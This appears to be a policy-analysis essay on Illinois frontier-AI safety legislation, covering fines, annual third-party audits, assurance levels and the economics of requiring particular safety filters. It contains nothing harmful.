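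The penalties are small for large AI developers. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. By comparison, if a developer spends $100 million a month running its models, a classifier that adds 5% to that cost would add $5 million a month. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that private citizens have no right to sue under it. The law therefore adds little to the liability that developers already face for harm.

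Distant start dates could tempt companies to wait, just as oil companies often left drilling until their leases were about to expire. But on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI published a framework designed to match the three state laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Writing a framework costs much less than running a safeguard, so this is weak evidence of how soon companies will adopt the more expensive measures.

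### What an audit can establish

The Illinois audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. An auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report. Anthropic's joint business group with Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, might raise questions under the financial-interest rule.

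An audit can show that a filter exists and that staff use it as the framework describes, but not that it prevents rare attacks, because the auditor has no more outcomes to study than the company does. Rivals may not learn much from a summary about how well the filter works either, so it would do little to end their wait for evidence.

Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that assess AI models, describe four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, for all leading AI systems. Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers is the second level, which gives auditors more access to confidential information. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or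 weeks of a change to the system. They want continuous monitoring and new reviews after major releases or incidents, whereas Illinois requires an audit once a year.

### The danger of freezing a poor measure in place

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that an Illinois AI accountability bill would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and that legislators moved its effective date from 2027 to 2028.

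Without settled standards, auditors may all copy an early checklist, and developers may then keep the measures on it. Brundage and colleagues also worry about box-ticking and propose a body to oversee the auditors. An outdated reporting requirement mostly wastes staff time, but a law that names a safeguard is more dangerous because companies may have to keep using that safeguard after something better appears.

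If the rule in the filter game also makes both firms keep running a filter that has failed, at a cost of 1 each in the second period, the expected loss is 0.9 when the chance of success is even. With $S$ at 40, this loss exceeds the benefit of ordering both firms to adopt rather than having one go first, which is only 0.35 in total. With $S$ at 100, the benefit is 3.35, so the order is still worthwhile. The objection is therefore strongest when a measure's benefit is modest or its chance of working is low.

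A regulator can avoid some of the problem by requiring a result and leaving the method open. For example, it can set a limit on wrongful refusals and let each developer choose its own filter. But for biological attacks, the regulator has no outcome it could measure in time, so it would have to either set a target for adversarial tests and keep changing the tests as attackers change their methods, or require a specific safeguard and accept that it may be the wrong one.

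A rule that requires a named safeguard is easier to defend if it expires unless the regulator renews it. But a firm that has not yet complied may stall in the hope that the rule will lapse. A subsidy that expires discourages stalling, because a firm that stalls loses the money. A government that is unsure about a filter could therefore pay for one trial first, and require everyone to use the filter only if the results are good or the possible harm is too great to wait for them.
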